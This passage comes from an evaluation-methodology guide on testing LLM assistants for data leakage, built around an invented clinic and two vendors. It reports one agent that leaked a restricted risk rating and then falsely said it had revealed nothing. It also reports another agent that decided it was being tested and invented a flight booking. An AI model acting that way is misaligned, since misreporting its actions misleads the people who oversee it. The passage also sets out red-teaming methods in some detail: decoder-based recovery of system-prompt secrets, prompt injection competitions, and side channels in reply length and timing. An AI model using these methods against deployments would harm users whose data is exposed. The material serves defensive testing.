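The paper's main comparison is between mean leak rates of 57.8% on internal channels and 27.2% on external ones. But the internal figure averages only two channels, and the external figure covers only the final answer, although the paper also classes tool inputs and logs as external. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, tool inputs leaked in 62% to 86% of scenarios across models, and logs leaked more often. Including them would probably have made the external average about as high as the internal one.

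Among the runs that leaked information through any channel, about 60% had a clean final answer, so testers who read only the final answers would miss them. The paper puts the missed violations at 41.7%, but that is their share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing.

Half of the scenarios had no attacker. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% for a weak attacker and 66.3% for a strong one, so the attacks made almost no difference to the rate. Elsewhere, the paper says attacks roughly doubled the rate, based on a separate set of tests without attacks that gave rates of 28% to 35%. Its own breakdown contradicts this claim, and the separate tests probably differed in some other way. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, but this appears to count every leak in a scenario with an attacker, including leaks that would have happened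 anyway.

It is debatable whether a message that no outsider sees counts as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that it does, because European, American and Quebec privacy rules limit unnecessary sharing inside an organisation as well as outside it. Systems also tend to store such messages, and an intruder who gets into one part of the system may be able to read them. But two agents that work for the same clinic with the same access rights only send each other information that both could have looked up. The paper defines leakage as unauthorised transmission across a trust boundary, and a message between two parts of one system may not cross one.

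If leakage means disclosure to someone who isn't entitled to the information, testers can settle most of these cases from the map. In the invented clinic, a clinical note in the log is a leak if receptionists can open the full log, even if no patient sees it. If the vendor's engineers can read the log, the note is a leak only if they aren't entitled to see it. If nobody unauthorised can read the log, testers should list the note separately as an internal exposure, because a later change to the log's permissions could make it a leak. A report that adds exposures and leaks together would make a system with several agents look worse than one with a single agent, even if nobody outside learned more.

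Keeping the two counts separate also shows which leaks a defence stops. In one test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a filter on final answers cut the leak rate in those answers from 48% to 1% but left the rate in internal channels at 31%. In another, they also filtered internal messages and memory, and internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, down from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks needed information that the filter had removed.

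### Leaks in ordinary tasks

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested leakage during routine work in a joint study published in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 tasks, such as preparing for new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. The agents had working email, calendars, files and databases, which also held information that the task didn't need. The study looked for five kinds of mistake:

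- failing to recognise sensitive data, such as a password
- sending information to the wrong audience
- breaking a written policy
- using more data than the task needs
- opening records or systems outside the task

Three large models, unnamed in the study, served as the agents. A fourth played the user and judged the results. For each task, the researchers wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling the data safely. They made the criteria as factual as possible, for example by asking whether an email contained an access key instead of "sensitive information". Both institutes ran every task ten times on each model, making 720 runs in all.

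Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The agents met most individual criteria, including at least 80% of the safety ones in every set, but a run failed if it missed even one. In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop order pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the models completed the task correctly in all ten attempts but broke at least one safety rule each time. Because a pushy customer is close to an adversary, some leaks in the study came from requests that were not wholly innocent.

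A leakage protocol needs a baseline of this kind because an attack score alone can't separate what the attacker achieved from what would have leaked anyway. Suppose both invented vendors leak 12% of targets under attack, but in ordinary bookings with the same number of messages, A leaks 10% and B leaks 1%. The attacks add about 2 percentage points for A and 11 for B. A clinic that chose A would leak records every day even without an attacker, while B leaks mainly when attacked. The number of messages has to match, or the comparison will partly measure the attacker's extra chances.

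The baseline also helps identify an assistant that looks safe only because it does nothing, such as one that never leaks a password by email because it never sends an email. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where the mistake could happen. They excluded those criteria from the safety score and reported how many there were, up to 19.1% in one set of runs. In one case, an agent was supposed to summarise software issues and remove the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge praised this as a protective measure, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never encountered the secrets. Under the same rule, if B's assistant in the invented clinic fails to open the record in 60 of 300 bookings and leaks in 12 of the other 240, its leak rate is 5%, not 4%.

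Testers also can't rely on what an agent reports about its own behaviour. In the refund task, only a supervisor was supposed to see a customer's internal risk rating. The agent correctly reasoned that it must not share the rating, but it included the rating in its message to the customer and afterwards reported that it had revealed nothing. In the flight task, an agent that couldn't open the booking site decided that it was in a test, invented a reservation and entered it in the calendar. Testers therefore have to check the agent's actual messages and tool calls, and the environment has to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat the task as a demonstration.

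The simulated user was another source of error. It sometimes made up booking details, which the agent then used, and in about 5% of Singapore's runs it started acting as the assistant. It made up fewer details when given more background about the task.

The institutes shared their tasks, models and criteria but built their software separately, and their results differed. On the tasks Singapore designed, one model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because each side had only 60 runs, but the study shows that a protocol has to specify the tools and the simulated user as well as the task.

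### Secrets that harmless answers reveal

All of these tests look for private content that leaves the system in some readable form. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked whether an answer can reveal a secret it doesn't contain. They explain that this could happen because a model told to protect a number tends to avoid it in other answers too, even when asked for random numbers, so the number's absence can reveal it.

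The attack is described as an inference game. A challenger gives a model some private context. The adversary sends k prompts from an allowed list, reads the answers, and guesses whether a statement about the context, such as "the user is pregnant", is true. The adversary sees only the answer text, not token probabilities. When the secret is a number, the adversary guesses each digit instead of answering yes or no.

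Before the game, the adversary prepares on the public version of the same model. He gives it secrets that he has made up and collects its answers. Because he knows these secrets, he can train a smaller model, the decoder, to recognise how the answers change with the secret. In effect, the decoder estimates P(r | p, b), the probability that the model gives answer r to prompt p when the secret has the value b. In the query phase, he sends his k prompts to the deployment that holds the real secret and chooses the value that makes all of the answers together most likely:

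guess = the value b with the largest P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

Preparation takes far more queries than the attack on the deployment. For two-digit secrets, the full preparation took 10,000 queries and cost about $134 on Claude Opus 4.6 at August 2026 prices. For four-digit secrets, the most successful method took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. After that, it apparently needed four messages to the deployment, one per digit. The adversary can use the same decoder against other customers of the same model.

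Fairoze and colleagues put the secret in the system prompt with an instruction to keep it private, so the experiment also tests system-prompt leakage. They first asked for the secret directly, making five requests for each of four secrets on each of eight models. None of the 160 requests worked. A conventional test would have passed all eight models, but 20 refusals from one model are still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

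The decoders did much better, using answers to requests that the models had no reason to refuse. They recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they got all four digits right 82% of the time on Opus and 44% on Gemini, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 times. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, on Gemini, against 10% by chance. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less. The paper says that neither leaked above chance at four digits or more, though it also reports that seven of the eight models leaked the first of eight digits more than 30% of the time, which must include Grok 4.1 Fast.

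These are best-case figures. For each model and secret length, the paper reports the most successful combination of decoder, prompt and number of queries, out of 18 prompt templates and some further variants. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended or conversational ones leaked almost nothing. The two-digit decoder's training data included every test value. A real adversary can also train on all 100 possible values, but the perfect score doesn't show that a decoder can recognise a value missing from its training data. The 82% is better evidence of that, because that decoder was tested on new values.

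The attack also depends on knowing the secret's length and on an instruction that marks one particular value as protected. The wording of that instruction had a large effect on Opus, where a decoder got 64% of digits right when the instruction was a long, formal policy and 5% when it was a single short line, below the 10% expected by chance. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got about 66% to 71% right under every wording. Firmer orders to keep a secret can therefore make the secret easier to recover. Testers should use the exact system prompt that customers will get, because a shortened version could hide the problem.

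Most real deployments hold more than one number. When Fairoze and colleagues added three other four-digit numbers to the context, guesses were completely correct 1.4% of the time on Opus and 2.3% on Gemini. Those rates are still at least 140 times better than chance, and the other numbers stayed hidden, but both rates are far below 82%. The two tests also seem to have used different decoders, so the extra numbers may not explain the whole drop.

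The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Among the three leaky models that the paper examines separately, the correlation is 0.50, which means very little with only three points.

The experiment on personal facts is more relevant to a clinic. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 facts about one fictitious user and had it write routine texts, such as an email explaining a change in productivity at work. The adversary had to tell whether a given fact had been in the context. One email never mentioned that the user had read two books about adoption, yet the decoder correctly inferred that this fact was in the context.

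The decoder's advantage (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a text judge that looked for explicit repetition of the facts. But the decoder flagged about 32% of the facts that were absent, along with about 64% of those that were present. With its threshold set to match the judge's false positive rate of 2.4%, it found 14% of the facts that were present, against 8.2% for the judge, which is a much smaller improvement. The judge was also a weak baseline, since one that looked for hints as well might have found more. The test covered a single user profile on a single model, and the adversary learned only that a fact had been in the context.

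This could matter in the invented clinic if the assistant has Mrs Adeyemi's whole record in its context when it writes to her insurer about a missed appointment. The insurer is entitled to the letter but not the record. Judges who read the letter may find nothing wrong with it, so testers would have to train a decoder, or compare letters written with two versions of her record, as Sternak and colleagues do with system prompts. If the assistant doesn't need the record for the letter, keeping it out of the context is simpler.

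### Reply length and timing

A chat product's side channels include reply length and response time. Fairoze and colleagues tested length separately on six of their models, using 178 real user requests and a one-digit secret, which a random guess gets right 10% of the time. A decoder that used only reply length identified the digit correctly 41% of the time on GPT-5.4, 54% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To check that the signal was real, they retrained the decoders with the secrets shuffled, and accuracy fell to about chance. The test set had only 80 cases, and the same ten digits appeared in training and testing.

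This may help a network observer, who can't read the encrypted replies but may be able to estimate their length from message sizes. Fairoze and colleagues did not test this on encrypted traffic. Some products send replies in small pieces or pad them with extra data, which changes what an observer can measure. A test for this adversary should give the tester only recorded traffic from the real product.

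Timing needs its own test. Suppose that the invented clinic's assistant refuses to say whether someone is a patient, but takes slightly longer to refuse when the record search has found a match. The skilled outsider can see reply times, so he could compare questions about Mrs Adeyemi with questions about matched controls, people whom the clinic has never treated. If a match adds 0.1 seconds on average and reply times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the difference is 0.25 standard deviations. For a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of missed leaks, the formula that Whitnall and Oswald give for hardware tests then requires about 500 messages, split evenly between her and the controls. His budget is 1,000 messages per record, so the route is within his reach. If the difference were 0.05 seconds, he would need about 2,000 messages, twice his budget.

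Testers should mix the two kinds of question in random order, because a server slowdown in the afternoon could otherwise make one kind look slower. They should also time the record search directly, without the model. If the search takes longer when it finds a match, the clinic can remove the difference there, for example by making every search take the same time. If the search takes the same time either way but the full assistant doesn't, the difference arises later, perhaps because the model has more text to process after a match.

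## Comparing results across vendors and deployments

In another set of invented results for the clinic, testers play the curious patient against both vendors' assistants, with 100 messages per record. They obtain the appointment dates of 12 of the 300 fictitious patients from vendor A's assistant and 24 from vendor B's. The clinic wants to conclude that A is safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify such a conclusion. The target quantities, meaning the probabilities the testers want to estimate, must be comparable, and each test must validly measure its own target. They illustrate the first condition with a hypothetical medical trial comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The result wouldn't show which drug is better, however many patients took part. No reasonable medical study would do this, but Chouldechova and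 colleagues find that studies of attacks on language models often make the same mistake.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the target quantity through a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criterion:** the true rule for what counts as a success, as an ideal expert would apply it.
- **Distribution of goals:** what attackers want, and how common each goal is.
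- **Conditions:** the attacker's information and resources, and anything else that helps or limits the attack.

The attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack under these conditions achieves a goal drawn from this distribution.

In the clinic's test, the success criterion is a correct appointment date tied to the right patient. The goals are the appointments of patients like the 300 fictitious ones, and the adversary profile, query budget and procedure set the conditions. If A's testers had played the curious patient and B's the receptionist, the two scores would estimate different probabilities, and more records would not make them comparable.

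A test can also mismeasure the quantity it targets. A judge that makes more mistakes on one vendor's replies distorts the comparison and can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one judge, but 64% and 36% under another.

Some of a test's goals may not be clear violations. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another team had used to test whether models break OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A leakage test has the same fault if some of its targets are facts the adversary is entitled to know, such as the clinic's phone number.

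Differences in leak rates between kinds of target are also hard to interpret. If a system leaks 10% of phone numbers and 2% of diagnoses, it may protect diagnoses better, or the testers may have found better questions about phone numbers.

Testing two products with the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If one product's developers trained their model on the test questions, the questions no longer measure both products equally well. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. A clinic with French-speaking and English-speaking patients needs different questions in each language, but it can compare the results if it defines a leak the same way in both.

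### One attempt or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two methods for making the chat model Llama 2 13B comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The researchers counted successes differently for the two methods. For their own, they generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token. A scoring program then chose the most promising answer, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer. For the rival method, they generated one answer per request. The 89% for their own method is therefore close to a best-of-many rate, the share of goals achieved at least once in many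 tries, while the 31% for the rival method is a one-shot rate.

If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent answers is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The extra tries alone could explain much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by testing 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that the rival method produces during its search.

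Another experiment tested whether the decoding settings themselves affected the success rate. It used the same 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A 3% chance of success per answer gives a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 answers.

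Repeating a plain request many times can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 specialised methods, the best reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge, and many of the others scored below 60%. These models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how safe current products are. But anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new attack should still compare it with plain repetition at the same budget.

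The same problem could mislead the invented clinic. Here are the two vendors' leaks at three points in the test:

| Records leaked out of 300 (invented) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 message | 1 | 2 |
| After 10 messages | 4 | 9 |
| After 100 messages | 12 | 24 |

B leaks about twice as much as A when both are tested with the same number of messages. But if B's advertised result were measured after one message and A's after 100, B would appear to leak a sixth as much as A.

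Some studies also report the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals. Testers who choose that prompt by its results on the same records will overstate its success. For example, if 50 prompts each have a 4% chance of leaking any given record, the best of them will probably score between 6% and 7% on a set of 300 records by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new records removes this bias. Researchers have no standard names for these counting rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one team used "Top-1" for success with any of several prompts, while another used it for the best single prompt. A report should therefore state its counting rule in full.

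CAISI, the US government centre that later wrote the draft AI 800-2, gives another example of repeated attempts in its *Technical Blog*. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using hidden instructions to try to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Applying the formula for repeated attempts to the 57% rate gives almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing.

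Other studies report the share of attempts that succeed, instead of the share of targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, and tried to make it do something harmful without revealing this to the user. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model would also score 0.5% if attackers succeeded in every scenario, once in 200 attempts at each.

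The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

### Settings that change the score

Vendors often release several dated versions of a model, called snapshots, under the same name. *Chasing Shadows*, a paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, measured how much leakage varies between snapshots. The researchers put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each snapshot, using 16 types of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the model's response.

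| Model name | Attempts that leaked the key, from oldest snapshot to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked more than three times as often as the older one, a gap far too large to be chance. The differences between snapshots of GPT-4, and between those of GPT-4 Turbo, are small enough to be chance. These models are old now, but a buyer who knows only a model's name still can't tell which snapshot a vendor tested.

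Evertz and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. CodeLlama 7B, in a version packaged by Ollama, leaked the key in 70% of attempts at 2 bits, 15% at 4 bits and 18% without quantisation. They conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable, but Ollama's version of Llama 2 7B leaked least at 2 bits, in 1.6% of attempts. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B leaked in 4% of attempts in Ollama's version and 30% in one packaged by TheBloke. A vendor that tests the full model but sells a quantised one could therefore publish a score that doesn't apply to its product.

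Researchers often leave these details out. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Readers could not identify the exact model in 53 of them (73.6%), and none of the papers discussed the problem. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the version identifier, the method and date of access, the prompt format, the quantisation level, the decoding settings and any processing of the output.

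Reasoning settings can differ even within one comparison. Dziemian and colleagues turned off "thinking" mode so that models without it wouldn't be at a disadvantage, but they left it on for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore be partly due to this setting.

Access to the same tool can also affect models differently. CAISI found that, in a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5 solved three and o3 solved one by finding solutions online. No other model it tested did this. A tester who looked only at the scores would have attributed those successes to skill.

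### Three kinds of comparison

The settings that should match depend on the buyer's question.

To help a company choose a model for an assistant, testers can put each model into an identical test deployment, with the same system prompt, tools, data and filters. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes gave two models the same simple agent software and simulated tools, then tested them for leaks of sensitive information, among other things. The shared prompt may suit one model better than another, so testers can repeat the comparison with a few different prompts to check.

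The clinic is choosing between finished products, so it should test A and B as sold, with each vendor's own prompt, filters and decoding settings. If A leaks less, the clinic won't know whether the model or a filter made the difference, but it doesn't need to know that to choose.

Testers compare one product across several customers to help a customer who already has that product in mind judge whether a published result applies to its own installation. A second invented clinic might use A's assistant but run the record search without checking who is logged in, and its leak rate could be much higher than 4%. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft AI 800-2, point to a growing number of field reports that agents perform differently in real deployments than on benchmarks. Their own preliminary findings, from 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, also suggest this.

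| Setting | Models in an identical test deployment | Products as sold | One product across customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot and quantisation | Differ by design; report both | Vendor's own; report | Same |
| System prompt | Same | Vendor's own; report version | Customer's own; report version |
| Decoding settings | Same where possible | Vendor's own; report | Customer's own; report |
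| Visible signals | Same | Whatever the product shows; report | Whatever each customer's users see; report |
| Filters | Same | Vendor's own; report | Customer's own; report |
| Tools | Same | Same tasks, vendor's own tools; report | Customer's own; report |
| Data | Same seeded records | Same seeded records | Same seeded records added to each installation |
| Adversary and query budget | Same | Same | Same |
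| Judge | Same rule, with error rates measured for each model | Same rule, with error rates measured for each vendor | Same rule, with error rates measured for each installation |

When testers compare products as sold, an equal query budget can mean the same number of messages or the same length of access. If A allowed 100 messages a day and B only 20, the curious patient could send A five times as many messages in his one day. Comparing both at 100 messages shows how well each assistant resists questions, while comparing A at 100 with B at 20 shows what he could get in one day. If B had leaked 12 records after 20 messages, as many as A leaked after 100, the two products would be equally safe against him, even though B leaked 24 after 100. The clinic should base its decision on the one-day comparison, but the report should include both because B could raise its limit later.

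### Fixed attacks and adaptive testers

Testers can send a fixed list of attacks to every product, or let an adaptive adversary attack each product with the same query budget. A fixed list takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, and the scores don't depend on the tester's skill. Its main weakness is that developers can prepare for the listed attacks.

CAISI found that testing with an old set of attacks can be misleading. The strongest attack in the existing set succeeded 11% of the time against the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random group of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in three simulated workplaces that its developers hadn't designed it for.

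A private test list stays useful for longer, but a vendor that hosts its own product can record every message testers send and prepare for the next test.

The source of the attacks can also bias a comparison. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A list of attacks built on a weak product may therefore be too easy for a strong one. Building the list on A alone also makes A look worse than B, because testers keep the attacks that worked on A.

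The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published are an extreme case. The team chose 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, but not against any of the closed models. They had good reason to hold back the more dangerous attacks, but the vendor of one of those closed models could now report a perfect score on the public set without having improved anything. Researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

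Adaptive testing avoids some of these problems, but its results depend on the testers. In the competition, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and people could switch between models at any time. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and randomised which one each participant saw first, to keep people from targeting famous brands. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers didn't clearly have higher attack success rates. However, participants could still use what they had learned from one model to attack another.

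The clinic can control effort more tightly. The same testers should attack both products, with the full budget available for every record. They should attack half of the records through A first and the other half through B first, so that neither product always faces the more practised adversary. If the clinic can afford it, a second team should repeat part of the test to show how much the scores depend on the testers.

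In the invented results, a program also sends both assistants the same fixed list of 100 messages per record. It obtains three records from A and 21 from B. A appears to leak a seventh as much as B on the fixed list, but it leaks half as much as B against adaptive testers. A's developers may have trained their assistant on well-known attacks, which helps against an attacker who copies questions from the internet but less against one who adapts. The adaptive score is the better basis for choosing a product. The fixed score is still useful because another laboratory can repeat the test exactly, and a different result would suggest that the product or its settings had changed.

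### Whether the gap between A and B is real

A leaked 4% of records and B leaked 8%, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.04 × 0.96/300 + 0.08 × 0.92/300) = 1.93 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. B probably leaks more, but the difference could be tiny.

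The samples are not really independent, because both products hold the same 300 records. Some records may be easy to obtain from any assistant, for example because the patient has an unusual name. A paired analysis takes account of this by comparing the products record by record. Let b be the number of records that leaked only from A, and c the number that leaked only from B. The difference in leak rates is (c − b)/300, and its standard error is:

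√(b + c − (c − b)²/300) / 300

The same totals of 12 and 24 can give quite different intervals:

| Leaked from both (invented) | Only from A | Only from B | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| 1 | 11 | 23 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 0.1 to 7.9 |

If every record that leaked from A also leaked from B, the evidence against B is much stronger than in the independent calculation. If no record leaked from both, the evidence is slightly weaker, and the interval of 0.1 to 7.9 is slightly too narrow. In that case, if each leaked record were equally likely to have come from either product, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 24 would occur about 6.5% of the time.

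Testers can do this analysis only if they keep the result for every record. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free program that takes a spreadsheet with one row for each item, system and score. The program also widens the intervals when testers compare several systems at once. Five vendors make ten pairs, which raises the chance that at least one pair looks different only by luck. A simple correction for ten comparisons would widen the independent interval for A and B to between −1.4 and 9.4 points, which includes zero.

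These intervals also depend on what the clinic wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The clinic's equivalents are the leak rate for these 300 fictitious records and the leak rate for all records like them. Because the fictitious patients don't need protection, the clinic is interested in the second rate.

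Uncertainty about the tested records can be very different from uncertainty about the wider population. Suppose system A leaks the same 12 of 300 records, and no others, in every test. There is then no uncertainty about those 300 records. But another set of 300 might contain six vulnerable records, or 18, so the approximate 95% interval for the wider population is still 1.8% to 6.2%.

NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, warns that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions. The usual formula, based on the average score and the number of questions, gives valid confidence intervals for the wider population but unnecessarily wide ones for the fixed set. Testing each question several times separates a model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions, and makes the estimates for both the fixed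 set and the wider population more precise.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. On data from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the same kind of statistical model, with a separate baseline for each prompt because it compares answers to the same prompts under different conditions. A clinic with two products and one run of each can use the simpler paired calculation.

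None of these methods can show that fictitious records leak as often as real ones. They also require some independence between records. If a tester discovers one question that works on every oncology patient and uses it 20 times, those 20 leaks reflect one discovery. The curious patient's profile rules this out, but human testers remember what worked. Dividing the records among several testers reduces the problem and shows whether one person found most of the leaks.

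The total also doesn't measure how harmful the leaks were. In CAISI's test, attacks succeeded much more often on some of the five tasks than on others, and the consequences ranged from a harmless email to the theft of a user's files. If all 12 of A's leaks were oncology appointments and all 24 of B's were dental check-ups, the clinic might reasonably prefer B. The report should therefore count leaks separately for each type of record.

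### Usefulness

An assistant can avoid leaks by refusing every request, so the comparison also needs a usefulness score, which is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant completes correctly. Some of these requests should resemble attacks, such as Mrs Adeyemi asking about her own oncology review, or her daughter calling with written permission. An assistant that refuses both may be refusing any message that mentions oncology.

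Seah and colleagues included usefulness in their pass rate. They counted refusing a harmful task as a pass, but refusing a harmless one as a failure, even if the agent had correctly ignored an instruction hidden in the material. Reports should score leakage and usefulness separately, because readers can't tell from a combined rate alone whether an assistant leaks or refuses too much.

In the invented test, A completes 270 of 300 legitimate requests and B completes 285. Choosing A would mean fewer leaks under attack but more patients having to phone the receptionist. Before it sees the results, the clinic should set the lowest usefulness score it will accept. Otherwise, it may adjust the standard to suit the vendor it already prefers.

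### A completed report form

The form should also record who ran and paid for the test. The developer of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own uncontaminated software engineering benchmark.

The form below contains only invented details. Its three parts cover the shared conditions, the two products and the comparison.

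| Shared conditions (invented) | Entry |
|---|---|
| Buyer's question | Which assistant should the clinic buy? Products tested as sold |
| Tested by | An independent laboratory, paid by the clinic |
| Dates | 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Targets | 300 fictitious patient records, identical in both products |
| Leak | The adversary's one final answer gives the patient's correct appointment date |
| Adversary | Curious patient, logged in, who knows the target's name and sees only answer text |
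| Query budget | 100 messages per record, one answer to each, with a fresh account for each record |
| Testers | Six people, each attacking the same 50 records in both products and starting with A for half of them |
| Judge | A program that compares the final date with the record |
| Usefulness required | At least 90% of legitimate requests completed |

| Product settings and results (invented) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
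|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | 3 September 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Quantisation | None | Vendor would not say |
| System prompt | Vendor's version 14 | Vendor's version 6 |
| Decoding settings | Vendor's default, temperature 0.7 | Vendor's default, value unknown |
| Filters | Checks replies for other patients' names | None |
| Tools | Record search, diary, email | Record search, diary, email |
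| Daily message limit | 100 | 100 |
| Leaks after 1, 10 and 100 messages | 1, 4 and 12 | 2, 9 and 24 |
| Leak rate after 100 messages, with 95% interval | 4.0% (1.8% to 6.2%) | 8.0% (4.9% to 11.1%) |
| Leaks among the 60 oncology records | 3 | 5 |
| Partial leaks (right month, wrong day) | 27 | 31 |
| Correct dates for 300 matched controls | 1 | 1 |
| Right month, wrong day for matched controls | 24 | 25 |
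| Leaks from the fixed attack list | 3 | 21 |
| Leaks in ordinary use, with the same number of messages | 1 | 2 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 270 of 300 (90%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Departures from the plan | None | A network fault at the laboratory on 5 November; testers resent 40 messages |

| Comparison (invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Records leaked | 8 from both, 4 only from A, 16 only from B |
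| Difference in leak rate | B higher by 4.0 points, paired 95% interval 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Legitimate requests completed by only one product | 9 only by A, 24 only by B |
| Difference in usefulness | B higher by 5.0 points, paired 95% interval 1.3 to 8.7 |
| Scope of the result | Records similar to these, attacked by a curious patient with 100 messages, on the listed versions and settings |

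## Deciding what a pass shows and how long it holds

Both invented assistants leaked records in November. Suppose vendor A then changes its product, and the laboratory repeats the test in December 2026 with 300 new fictitious records, again playing the curious patient with 100 messages per record. This time nothing leaks. Vendor A wants to advertise its assistant as safe, and the clinic has to decide how much of that claim to believe.

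### What 300 clean records rule out

Let θ be the probability that a record of this kind leaks within the query budget. If the records are independent, the chance that all n of them stay hidden is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

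If a test of 300 fictitious records finds no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.99%, or roughly 3/n for n records. In a clinic with 20,000 real patients whose records behave like the fictitious ones, a leak rate at that bound would expose about 200 patients.

| Records tested, with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

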